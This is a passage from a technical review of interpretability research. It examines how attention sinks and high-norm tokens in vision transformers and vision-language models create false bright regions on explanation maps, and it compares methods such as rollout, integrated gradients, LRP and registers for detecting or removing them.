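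Seven of the ten models had strong visual sinks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image received 66% of the attention to the image. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks almost unchanged, so the sinks are very unlikely to mark the regions the model used to answer the question. In Pixtral-12B, a single sink at a fixed position in the grid received 76% of the attention to the image.

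The visual sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the language model's own sink, which was usually the first token of the text. The team removed the visual sinks by changing their keys only along that direction, to match the median image token, and left queries and values unchanged. The table shows results for the four models that have strong sinks and let every layer attend to the whole text.

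| Model | Largest share of image attention on one token | Most-attended token on the object | Accuracy | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |

Before the change, the most-attended image token in these models was never on the object. Afterwards it often was, yet the answers were nearly the same. The object received no more attention than before, but it rose in rank because the sinks received less. The freed attention went to the sink in the text, whose share grew by 10 to 21 percentage points. The models therefore don't need these particular image tokens as sinks, but they may still need a sink somewhere.

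So little changed because the visual sinks had short value vectors, less than a tenth as long as the median image token's in these models. The sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image, but their contribution was only 3% to 16% as long as the whole attention output.

That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first range counts only attention to the image, while the second also includes contributions from the text. The method in the worked example gives a fairer estimate. If sinks receive 70% of the image attention and their values are a tenth of the usual length, they contribute 0.07 and the other image tokens contribute 0.30, so the sinks account for about 19% of the image's total contribution.

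These sinks come mainly from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and their visual sinks receive 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. The result therefore doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues' evidence that sinks from the vision encoder can hold a coarse summary of the picture.

Gemma-4 shows why one can't assume a visual sink is empty. Most of its layers use a sliding window, and the question is usually too far from the start of the text to attend to the sink there. In those layers, a few image tokens act as sinks instead. They receive 62% to 80% of the image attention, and their values are of ordinary size. Their contribution was at least as long as the whole output, which is possible because other contributions partly cancelled it. Subtracting it greatly changed the output's direction.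 Zhang and colleagues conclude that Gemma-4 reads its image sinks. It is less clear whether it reads anything specific to the picture, since a large contribution that was the same for every picture would give the same measurements.

An empty sink can still cause errors when another program relies on the attention map. One such program crops the most-attended region and shows it to the model again at higher resolution. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the object 78% of the time using the original map and 10% of the time using the map without sinks.

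### A classifier of RNA sequences

Attention can also differ from importance in models that don't process images. Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos (2026), in *A Transformers Analysis Pipeline (TrAP) to Evaluate LINE-1 RNA Sequence Content*, trained a transformer on short RNA sequences. It classifies each sequence as coming from one of two groups of LINE-1, a family of DNA elements that have copied themselves throughout the genome, or from neither. Each token stands for 17 consecutive letters, and the classifier is 95.9% accurate.

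In the LINE-1 sequences, the attention each token received in the last layer, averaged over heads, was essentially unrelated to its score from integrated gradients. This method gradually changes a blank input into the real one and adds up how much each token affects the class score along the way. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.01 and an ordinary correlation of −0.04.

Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos conclude that raw attention is not a reliable measure of importance. The near-zero correlation between attention and integrated gradients shows that the two methods can't be used interchangeably, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. Integrated gradients gives negative scores to tokens that count against the predicted class, while attention is never negative. If the model attended strongly to evidence on both sides, the correlation could be close to zero even though attention was high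 on the tokens that mattered. Comparing attention with the absolute value of each score would test that.

Integrated gradients scores the input tokens, while last-layer attention scores vectors that already combine information from different tokens. Either that mixing or a sink could make the two methods disagree, so their disagreement isn't evidence for sinks in particular.

### Real shortcut or stored information?

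A map that highlights the background can be correct. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may use the grass to recognise cows, and the map should then highlight the grass. When Shi and colleagues call background patches "shortcuts", they mean convenient places to represent the object, not cues that help to identify it.

In the worked example, replacing pixels shows whether the sink's region is evidence. Suppose the sink's value of 5 came entirely from its own pixels. The token-level map would still give it 87%, correctly, and replacing those pixels with a different background would remove most of the score. If 90% of the value came from the object instead, replacing the sink's pixels would remove only about 9% of the score, while replacing the object would remove 89%.

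Distinguishing stored object information from an empty sink requires changing a vector inside the model. Changing pixels isn't enough, because the answer depends on the object in both cases. A researcher can instead run the classifier on two photographs that are identical except for the object. The highlighted background patch has the same pixels in both, so any difference between its two vectors must come from elsewhere in the picture. The researcher then replaces the patch's vector in the first run with its vector from the second.

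| Change | Real reliance on the background | Object information stored there | Empty sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the highlighted patch's pixels | Answer changes | Little effect | Little effect |
| Replace the object's pixels | Little effect | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Insert the patch's vector from the photograph with the other object | Little effect | Answer moves towards the other object | Little effect |

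The swap has to happen after the model has copied the information and before the CLS token reads it. If several patches hold copies, the researcher has to swap them together. New pixels may also move the sink to another patch. If the bright spot moves and the answer stays the same, that too is evidence that the model did not really rely on the original patch.

On average, the masking results from Shi and colleagues fit the last two columns better than the first. But a model may rely on the background in only some images, so the tests are most useful when researchers report results for each image.

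The replacement also has to be something the model could plausibly encounter. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares four ways of erasing what registers hold, each applied after every layer: setting the register vectors to zero, replacing them with their average over many images, replacing them with random noise with the same mean and variance, and swapping them between images. It then measures how well a linear classifier can recognise ImageNet pictures from the CLS token.

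| Small model | Unchanged | Registers set to zero | Average registers | Random noise | Registers swapped between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | 67.3% | 48.4% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| DINOv3 | 62.0% | 25.4% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

The three changes other than zeroing show that the classifier needs only vectors that resemble normal registers. These don't have to come from the right image, even though a probe could read the image's class from individual registers. Zeroing alone would suggest instead that the registers hold information the classifier needs.

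Registers don't correspond to any part of the image, so they can't create a false region on a map of the patches. Swapping high-norm background patches between photographs that differ only in the object would show whether a classifier's answer depends on object information stored in those patches.

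## Which explanation methods avoid the error, and how can a map be tested?

To handle both cases in the four-patch example, an explanation method has to account for the value vector, so that an empty sink stays dark. It also has to trace copied content back through earlier layers to the pixels it came from.

### Raw attention and rollout

The simplest map takes the attention from the CLS token to patch $j$ and averages it over $H$ heads:

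$$M_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} A^{h}_{\mathrm{CLS},j}.$$

No value vector appears in the formula, so an empty sink that gets 80% of the attention also gets 80% of the map.

Attention rollout tries to account for the mixing between layers. It averages the heads, adds the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A^{\ell} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^{\ell,h}\Big), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{L}\hat A^{L-1}\cdots \hat A^{1}.$$

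In rollout, the map is the CLS token's row of the result. Chefer, Gur and Wolf point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that this map is the same for every class, because rollout uses only attention weights.

Rollout still ignores value vectors, and multiplying across layers can make a sink look stronger. Suppose a sink receives a share $a$ of every other token's attention in each layer and attends only to itself. After $L$ layers, its share of the rollout map is $1-(1-a/2)^L$. With $a=0.2$ and 12 layers, that is 72%, even though the sink received only 20% of each other token's attention in any layer. If the sink spreads its own attention as the other tokens do, its share stays at about 20%.

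### Attention weighted by gradients

Another family multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score $y$ with respect to that weight. The weight $A_{ij}$ affects $y$ only through the head's output $o_i$, so

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = A_{ij}\,(g_i\cdot v_j), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}.$$

Because the formula now includes the value vector, a sink with a near-zero value gets a near-zero score, however much attention it receives. If the sink holds content copied from the object, it gets a high score, which is correct for the token but not for the patch's pixels. In the four-patch example, the sink gets 6% of the total score in the first case and 87% in the second.

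BiCAM, from Su and Luo's *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), sums the same product over the last two thirds of the layers and keeps the negative scores, which most methods discard. It also softens the attention by halving its raw scores before the softmax. In the example, this would lower the sink's share of attention from 80% to 54%, but the classifier itself doesn't use the softened weights.

Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with rollout. For each layer they multiply the attention gradients by relevance scores $R$ (from the LRP family described below), keep the positive part and average over heads:

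$$\bar A^{\ell} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h\big(\nabla A^{\ell,h}\odot R^{\ell,h}\big)^{+}.$$

They then multiply the layers' matrices, which should carry credit for copied content back to its source. But if we write each layer's matrix as $I+M^{\ell}$, the product is $I+\sum_\ell M^{\ell}$ plus terms that multiply two or more of the $M$ matrices. When the entries of $M$ are small, those terms are tiny, and most of the credit stays on the patch that the CLS token read directly.

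*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) explains the words that a vision-language model generates. It uses the gradient $g_i\cdot v_j$ without multiplying it by the attention weight, and gives more weight to heads that respond more to the image than to the text. The paper reports that the gradient is negligible at the high-norm background tokens that make raw attention maps misleading, and that the method therefore suppresses those tokens.

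The evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures. Bright spots circled on the raw attention maps are missing from the DEX-AR maps. The formula gives good reason to expect this for empty sinks. But DEX-AR also filters heads, so the pictures don't isolate the gradient's effect. The team also doesn't report how often the spots disappear. They conclude that the tokens don't causally drive the choice of word, but a gradient can't establish this because it covers only small changes. Sinks with ordinary value vectors, like those in Gemma-4, could still appear bright on a DEX-AR map.

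### Gradients at the pixels

For integrated gradients, which Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos used on RNA, let $x$ be the real image and $x'$ the reference image, often a blank one. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

The scores add up to $y(x)-y(x')$. Because the method assigns credit to pixels and not to tokens deep in the network, it credits copied content to the pixels it came from. If attention stayed fixed along the path in the four-patch example, the object's pixels would get 89% of the credit and the sink's own pixels 9%.

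Attention doesn't stay fixed, though, and this matters even for an empty sink. For one head, let $s_j$ be token $j$'s raw attention score before the softmax. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = A_j\; g\cdot(v_j-o),$$

where $o$ is the head's whole output. With an empty sink, the output in the example is 0.64, so the gradient is $0.80\times(0.05-0.64)=-0.47$ for the sink and $0.10\times(5-0.64)=0.44$ for the object. The sink has the larger gradient because more attention to it would shrink everything else. If small changes to its pixels alter how much attention it draws, a map of absolute gradients could make an empty sink the brightest spot. The map would correctly show sensitivity, but the region would contain no evidence for the class.

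### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the last layer to the first. For a linear layer with weights $w_{ji}$, input $j$ receives

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'}w_{j'i}}\,R_i .$$

Each input gets credit, called relevance, in proportion to its contribution, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (the conservation property).

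A simpler method, gradient × input, lacks that property in transformers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that at a normalisation step

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \Big(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, only about a millionth of the relevance survives. The reason is that normalisation cancels any change in a vector's length, and gradient × input measures the effect of exactly that change. A high-norm token has an even larger variance, so it would lose even more, apart from what bypasses the normalisation through the residual stream.

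Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants. In an attention head, relevance then flows back in proportion to attention times the token's vector:

$$R(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij}x_j}{\sum_{j'}A_{ij'}x_{j'}}\,R(o_i).$$

These layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rules treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer, so a position with a near-zero value vector still receives little relevance. Relevance that reaches a sink with copied content continues back through the earlier layers, and in the four-patch example 90% of it reaches the object. However, the rules assign no relevance to queries and keys, so they can't explain why the model attended to a sink. AttnLRP, a later version, sends relevance through queries and keys, so an empty sink may receive some through its key.

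### Masking the input

Masking replaces patch $k$ with other content and measures the change:

$$\Delta_k = y(x) - y(x \text{ with patch } k \text{ replaced}).$$

Occlusion, which removes one patch at a time and measures the change in the output, needs no access to the model's internals. It correctly scores a sink that is empty or holds information from other patches, as long as removing a patch doesn't move the sink. But if two patches show the same evidence, removing either one may not change the output, so methods such as LIME and SHAP mask many combinations of patches.

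The replacement can also move the sink. In models whose high-norm tokens tend to appear at patches that resemble their neighbours, one could appear at a flat grey square. If the position vector determines where the sink is, changing the pixels does not move it.

| Method | Empty sink | Sink with content from the object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout | Bright | Bright |
| Attention × gradient, BiCAM | Dark | Bright |
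| Integrated gradients on pixels | Dark, unless its pixels affect where attention goes | Credit goes mainly to the object |
| LRP to the input, with attention held constant | Dark | Credit goes mainly to the object |
| Masking | Dark, unless the fill moves the sink | Credit goes mainly to the object |

These entries follow from the formulas. Su and Luo did not test BiCAM on sinks, and real networks are less tidy than the example.

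### Giving position its own relevance

When a model adds position vectors to its tokens, those vectors also receive part of the relevance. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed that LRP methods for transformers left this part out and reported only the content's share. In DeiT, they measured the missing part at 16.75% of the total relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small one and 9.22% in the base one.

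Their method, position-aware LRP, treats each input as a pair made up of a token and its position. Let $z_i=E_i+P_i$ be the vector that enters the first layer, the sum of the token's content and position vectors. The position receives

$$R(P_i) = P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\epsilon},$$

calculated separately for each coordinate. If a coordinate holds 2 from the content and 6 from the position, position gets 75% of its relevance. The same rule works for sines and cosines.

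For RoPE, the team treats the rotation in every layer as a separate input. A token's rotation gets half the relevance of its rotated query plus half that of its rotated key. The final score adds the positive parts of everything, where $k$ runs over layers and $d$ over coordinates:

$$R_i = \sum_d R(E_i)_d^{+} + \sum_k\sum_d R(P_{i,k})_d^{+}.$$

The team compared this with AttnLRP, which supplies the content part of the score. In one test they removed the least relevant pixels first, so accuracy should stay high if the map is good. In another they removed the most relevant first, so accuracy should fall quickly. The scores below are areas under the accuracy curve for the predicted class, and the last column measures overlap with the object's outline.

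| DeiT model | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 43.8 → 50.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 52.9 → 55.9 |
| Small | 50.7 → 53.5 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 50.0 → 51.7 |
| Base | 52.2 → 55.0 | 10.8 → 9.9 | 50.1 → 51.4 |

Position-aware LRP is clearly better at finding what the model can do without, but the results are mixed for finding what the model needs most. The method also did worse in the base model when the scoring used the correct class instead of the predicted one.

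The gains in language models vary more. On film reviews, an error score from one of the masking tests fell by 14.5% in Llama 2 7B. For Tiny-LLaMA, Bakish and colleagues report an improvement of 51.41%, but that figure matches the version that uses position alone, and in their table the full method improved the score by 39%. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, the gain was about 7.7%.

Maps of the position part alone often scored about as well as AttnLRP, and in pictures they covered whole snakes and birds where AttnLRP picked out a few patches. The team takes this as a sign that position carries its own kind of evidence. But there may be a less interesting explanation, because the position part in the formula is a reweighted version of $R(z_i)$, the relevance of the whole token. If every patch had the same position vector, that vector would contain no information about position,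 but the "position" map would still be brightest where the whole token mattered most.

One of their proofs also has a gap. It describes two tokens whose output depends only on position, to which ordinary LRP gives scores of zero, but the calculation leaves out the softmax. With the softmax included, the two attention weights sum to one. Because both tokens have the same value vector, the output is then the same wherever they are, and zero is the right score.

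### Can position relevance brighten a fixed cell?

In the SigLIP encoder that Larchenko and colleagues studied, the position vector of cell (12,1) was about 14 times as long as the average, with most of that length in one coordinate. If a coordinate contains 300 from the position and 3 from the picture, 99% of its relevance goes to position. Whenever that relevance is positive, including position's share in the map brightens that cell, whatever the picture shows there.

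Adding only the positive parts makes this worse. Suppose position contributes 10 to a coordinate, content contributes −9, and the coordinate's relevance is 1. The rule assigns 10 to position and −9 to content, which correctly add up to 1, but the final score keeps only the 10. Chefer and colleagues had already warned that LRP scores can become very large when two vectors nearly cancel, and they rescaled the scores to prevent it.

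The rule for ALiBi has a similar problem. ALiBi's bias depends only on the offset $i-j$, but the rule gives token $i$ the share $i/(i-j)$. For tokens 10 and 9, token 10 gets 10 times the relevance of the bias. For tokens 1,000 and 999, token 1,000 gets 1,000 times the relevance, although the bias is the same for both pairs. The rule would therefore make later positions look more important. Bakish and colleagues derived this rule but tested only models with RoPE or learned position vectors.

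A fixed bright cell on a position-aware map may be correct, because the position vector may affect the output. In that case, the map should not attribute the effect to the pixels in that cell. Showing the content and position parts as separate maps would avoid this confusion, and averaging the position part over many unrelated images would show whether it favours certain cells. The published tests don't settle whether a fixed bright cell is an error, because masking a patch's pixels leaves its position vector in place.

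### Comparing the methods

Su and Luo compared four methods on ImageNet with a base-size ViT. They masked the 196 patches one by one, setting each to zero, and measured the area under the resulting curve. Their faithfulness score is the area when the least important patches are masked first minus the area when the most important are masked first.

| Method | Least important first | Most important first | Faithfulness |
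|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.27 |
| LRP-based, from Chefer and colleagues | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.34 |
| AGCAM, attention combined with gradients | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.37 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.38 |

Rollout does worst and every method that uses gradients does better, which fits the formulas. The result doesn't show that BiCAM beats LRP in general, because the method labelled LRP is the hybrid with rollout, not the version from Ali and colleagues or AttnLRP. BiCAM's small lead over AGCAM comes entirely from the "least important first" column, perhaps because BiCAM keeps negative scores, so patches that count against the class are removed first.

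Su and Luo also limited BiCAM to the last eight layers because those maps matched the objects' outlines much better than maps from all 12. The eight-layer maps were slightly less faithful, though, scoring 0.463 on another set of photographs compared with 0.475 for all 12 layers.

In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) got a different ranking on photographs of Mexican buildings, using two common scores. Deletion replaces the most important pixels first, and a fast fall in the class score gives a lower, better result. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, and a fast rise gives a higher, better result. Rollout was better on insertion, at 0.848 against 0.552 for AttnLRP, but AttnLRP was better on deletion, at 0.315 against 0.345.

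Their own method applies rollout to each head separately and keeps only values well above that head's average. The version that uses class gradients had the best insertion and deletion scores. The filter is meant to remove noise, but sinks are also defined by unusually high attention, and the method gives the most weight to the head with the highest peak. The version without gradients had the best score on one measure of how little a map changes when the input changes. A map dominated by the same sink in every picture would also do well on that measure.

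Removal scores may reveal little about sinks, as DEX-AR's results show. DEX-AR removed pixels from ImageNet pictures and measured how much harder it became for LLaVA-1.5 to predict the right words. Raw attention came second of eight methods, scoring 2.17 to DEX-AR's 2.31. But its maps had only a 19.1% overlap with object outlines, compared with 36.3% for DEX-AR's. The removal test takes away 10% of the image at a time, so a handful of sink patches would disappear in the first step along with dozens of others and hardly affect the score.

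### Why the scores are fallible

Deletion and insertion tests both depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet with different fills, such as zeros, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly from one fill to another.

They proved that this happens even in a linear model, $y=w\cdot x+b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by $w_ix_i$, while adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_i/2$ on average. If the weights are 3 and 1 and the inputs are 0.2 and 1, the second feature matters more when features are set to zero (1.0 against 0.6), but the first matters more when noise is added (1.5 against 0.5). Testing with zeros therefore favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, while testing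 with noise favours the plain gradient. Su and Luo's comparison used only zeros, which may have helped BiCAM.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but only because the methods got 80% of their insertion score on images that were still very unlike the training data. On such images, the score mainly rewards whatever makes the picture look normal again soonest. Picard and colleagues found no common fill that both removed information well and produced realistic images. They proposed generating a fill for each model, designed to activate none of the features in its second-to-last layer.

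Another check is to train the same model several times and see whether the maps agree. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, trained 90 networks on electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten for each of nine diagnoses, and applied 12 explanation methods. The networks were all accurate, but maps of the same ECG from networks that differed only in their random starting weights had an average correlation of 0.52. By method, it ranged from 0.29 for Guided GradCAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

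These were convolutional networks without attention, so sinks can't be the cause. Two networks may use different parts of a heartbeat to reach the same diagnosis, so low agreement doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. Maps can also agree for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are good. When the team replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, SmoothGrad's maps still somewhat resembled the originals, which means that part of their consistency comes from the input. SmoothGrad did poorly on this test but did best when the team disturbed the highlighted parts of the signal.

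### Position preferences without sinks

Some methods favour certain positions even when no position contains evidence. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, created texts of 20 random tokens, such as commas and full stops, and labelled each text at random. They trained BERT, which has learned position vectors, and the newer ModernBERT, which uses RoPE, ten times each. They recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked highest. A method with no positional preference should rank every position highest equally often.

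They measured the deviation from that on a scale from 0 to 1. On texts of commas and full stops, plain gradients scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where they strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. Across three kinds of text and both models, plain gradients differed most from the other methods in five of the six combinations.

ModernBERT had a lower average position bias on two kinds of text, and the models tied on the third. The lower bias might be due to RoPE, but the models also differ in size and training data. The 0.66 shows that relative encoding doesn't prevent a strong preference.

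Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the explanation methods, because the labels were unrelated to position. But a classifier trained on random labels can still react more strongly to changes at the start of a text, and plain gradients would then reflect a real sensitivity. Since the methods gave different results, a position preference found with only one of them can't be taken as a fact about the model. Two standard faithfulness scores were close to zero for every method, so they couldn't detect the problem.

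The team also ran a version of the shifting test on recognising causal statements, a task the models had learned almost perfectly. They placed three sentences in all six orders. BERT's maps gave slightly more importance to the last sentence, whichever one it was. On texts with causal statements in ModernBERT, the bias was 0.01 with LIME and 0.11 with a form of SHAP, so even a well-trained model can appear biased or unbiased depending on the method.

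### Checking one bright region

Asking four questions about a bright region is a better way to test whether it is false than relying on a single method or score, since none can establish this alone. The questions are ordered from least to most effort.

1. **Does it recur across inputs?** Average the maps over unrelated inputs and shift the content, as described earlier.
2. **Is its value vector small?** Multiply the value's length by the attention it receives, and compare the result with the total for all tokens. Do this in every head and layer where the region draws attention, since a sink can be empty in one and not in another.
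3. **Does masking its pixels change the output?** Use at least two realistic fills, and mask random regions of the same size for comparison. Check whether the bright spot moves.
4. **Does cutting attention to it change the output?** Set the other tokens' attention to it to zero, rescale the rest to sum to one, and compare with cutting random tokens.

The first answer helps explain the region's location, but it doesn't show whether the region is evidence, because a spot that moves with the content may be either a background sink or real evidence. The other three answers combine as follows, whether or not the region recurs.

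| Value's contribution | Masking changes output | Cutting changes output | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | No | An empty sink that the model can do without |
| Small | No | Yes | An empty sink that the model uses to limit other updates; the region is not evidence |
| Small | Yes | No | The pixels matter by a route that the cut missed, or the fill disturbed the model |
| Small | Yes | Yes | Masking probably moved or removed a sink that the model needs; try a similar background as the fill |
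| Ordinary | No | No | The token passes on something the answer doesn't need, or other tokens hold copies |
| Ordinary | No | Yes | The token matters but its pixels don't; it passes on a constant or content from elsewhere |
| Ordinary | Yes | No | Probably real evidence that also reaches the answer through other tokens |
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes | Most likely real evidence |

When a token's value vector is of ordinary size and affects the output but the token's pixels don't, swapping the vector between two inputs can show whether it holds a constant or copied content. When the value is small but cutting attention to the token changes the output, setting the value to zero while leaving the attention unchanged is a useful control. If the output stays the same, the model needs attention to go to that token but doesn't need the value it sends.

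For the visual sinks in Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues have already answered the second question (the values are small) and largely answered the fourth (the model can do without most of the attention). Masking the pixels under those sinks would show whether the regions still affect the output in some other way.

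## What removes the false regions, and does the computation go with them?

Checking bright regions one at a time is slow, so many researchers have tried to change the model to prevent false ones. Such a change can move a sink's computation elsewhere, replace it with another mechanism, or break it, and the map may look equally clean in all three cases.

### Registers

The best-known remedy is to add registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Darcet and colleagues insert them just after the model turns the patches into vectors. Each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, and it takes part in attention like any other token. The model discards the registers after the last layer.

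The team trained DINOv2-L and base-size versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III with and without registers. With registers, none of the three had high-norm patches. In DINOv2, one register was enough to remove the visible bright spots, although the team used four in its main experiments.

Cleaner features did not always help the object-finding algorithm LOST. On the set of photographs described earlier, its success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% with OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP may not have benefited because its value matrices already filter out most of what is unusual about the high-norm tokens.

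Registers have a small effect on classification. In the 2026 replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues, they raised DINOv2-G's ImageNet accuracy from 86.90% to 87.29%, and the accuracy of the three smaller models by 0.38 to 0.68 points. The small and base models gained about as much as the largest even though their final vectors have no clear outliers, so removing outliers probably doesn't explain the gain. Fesser and colleagues trained a large ViT without labels, three times with registers and three times without them. Average ImageNet accuracy was 69.3% with registers and 69.4% without. But registers raised a standard overlap score for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, from 43.8 to 49.9 on one dataset and from 16.6 to 18.7 on another. Registers seem to help most when a task needs good information about each patch.

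The sinks remain when registers are added. In DINOv2-G with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers draw nearly all the sink attention and act as both no-op and broadcast sinks. Su and colleagues likewise describe registers as reallocating the sink, not eliminating it. The patch map is clean because the sink is now on the registers, which the map leaves out.

The registers also hold information about the image. Drexlin and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw images from DINOv2's patches and registers. When they replaced an image's registers with those from a recoloured copy but kept its patches, the average colour of the redrawn image moved towards the copy's. The decoder was trained to use the registers, so this doesn't show that DINOv2 itself needs their content. When Baxevanakis and colleagues added the registers to a classifier's inputs, alongside the CLS token and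 the average patch, accuracy fell slightly for the small and base models and rose by 0.12 points for the large one.

Registers also do not fix the mismatch that Shi and colleagues measured, where the patch most similar to the CLS token often lies outside the object. Adding registers removed the high-norm tokens from both a ViT trained on labels and OpenCLIP, but the share of images where the most similar patch was on the object fell from 42.7% to 41.5% for the ViT and from 39.8% to 37.6% for OpenCLIP. Registers can therefore clean up a map of attention or vector length without improving a map of similarity to the CLS token.

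### Moving high-norm tokens without retraining

Adding registers this way requires retraining the model. Jiang and colleagues avoid that by using the neurons that create high-norm tokens. They find these neurons by running the model on sample images and marking every patch whose vector has a norm above a threshold. They then average each neuron's activation over the marked patches, in the layers up to the point where the high-norm vectors appear, and keep the neurons with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP-B/16 and 45 in DINOv2-L.

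Next they add one token to the input, initialized to zeros, and shift the neurons' activity onto it the same way they moved it between patches. This token, which they call a test-time register, then takes over the role of the high-norm patches. The table shows the results for DINOv2-L.

| Measure | Original | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
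| Segmentation score | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 |
| Objects found by LOST | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Overlap of attention map with object | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |

The test-time register gives most of the benefit of trained registers without changing the model's weights. In OpenCLIP, it increased the attention map's overlap with the object from 34.7 to 40.0 but made almost no difference to object discovery with LOST. Zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3% for OpenCLIP-B/16 and 76.4% for the large version. Individual answers could still have changed, so it would be useful to know how often the model gives the same answer with and without the register.

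The team also tested what happens if the neurons' activity has nowhere to go. Setting it to zero at every token lowered OpenCLIP-B/16's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a constant key $k'$ and value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}v_j + e^{s'_i}v'}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s'_i}}, \qquad s'_i = \frac{q_i\cdot k'}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score. With $k'$ and $v'$ set to the test-time register's average key and value over 1,000 images, accuracy returned to 71.3%, and the model no longer had high-norm tokens in any layer.

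This is the clearest evidence of what must remain when the bright spots are removed. The classifier needs something to attend to in place of the high-norm tokens, but this replacement can be the same for every image. If the classifier had relied on a summary of the image stored in those tokens, a constant could not have restored its accuracy. The result covers only one model and one task, though it agrees with the earlier experiments that replaced registers with their averages.

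The blocking experiments in Stable Diffusion 3 suggested that some models can do without what a sink does altogether, at least for some purposes. But *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* points out that such a test can rule out a need for sinks only for the outcomes it measures.

Jiang and colleagues also added a test-time register to the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about pictures. They didn't pass the register to the language model, so it received no high-norm tokens. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. Luo's team had found that such tokens hold a coarse summary of the picture in related models, so either the other patches hold enough of the same information or these benchmarks don't need it.

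The cleaner attention maps also helped find mistakes. In one example, the question was about the man closest to the camera, and the map showed the model attending to the wrong place.

### Gates and a separate route for shared information

Another approach is to give the model a different way to do what a sink does. A no-op sink lets a head leave a token unchanged. Gated attention does this directly, by multiplying the head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1:

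$$\tilde o_i = o_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta x_i + b_\theta).$$

The gate depends on the token $x_i$ that receives the update. If the gate is near zero, the token hardly changes, wherever the head attends. Clipped softmax, an earlier method that Fesser and colleagues discuss, stretches the range of attention weights slightly below zero and then sets negative weights to zero. If the stretch lowers a weight of zero to −0.03, weights split evenly over 196 patches all become zero, and so does the head's output.

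Neither method gives the model a new way to share information among all its tokens, as a broadcast sink can. Fesser and colleagues built one, which they call a global pathway. In each layer it forms a weighted average $g$ of all the tokens and adds it back to each of them:

$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_V x_j, \qquad x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + o_i + \gamma_i W_O g .$$

The weights $\pi_j$ come from a softmax over one learned score per token, and $\gamma_i$ is a gate that sets how much of the average goes to token $i$. Since $g$ is not a token, no token can attend to it, and it can't show up as a bright spot.

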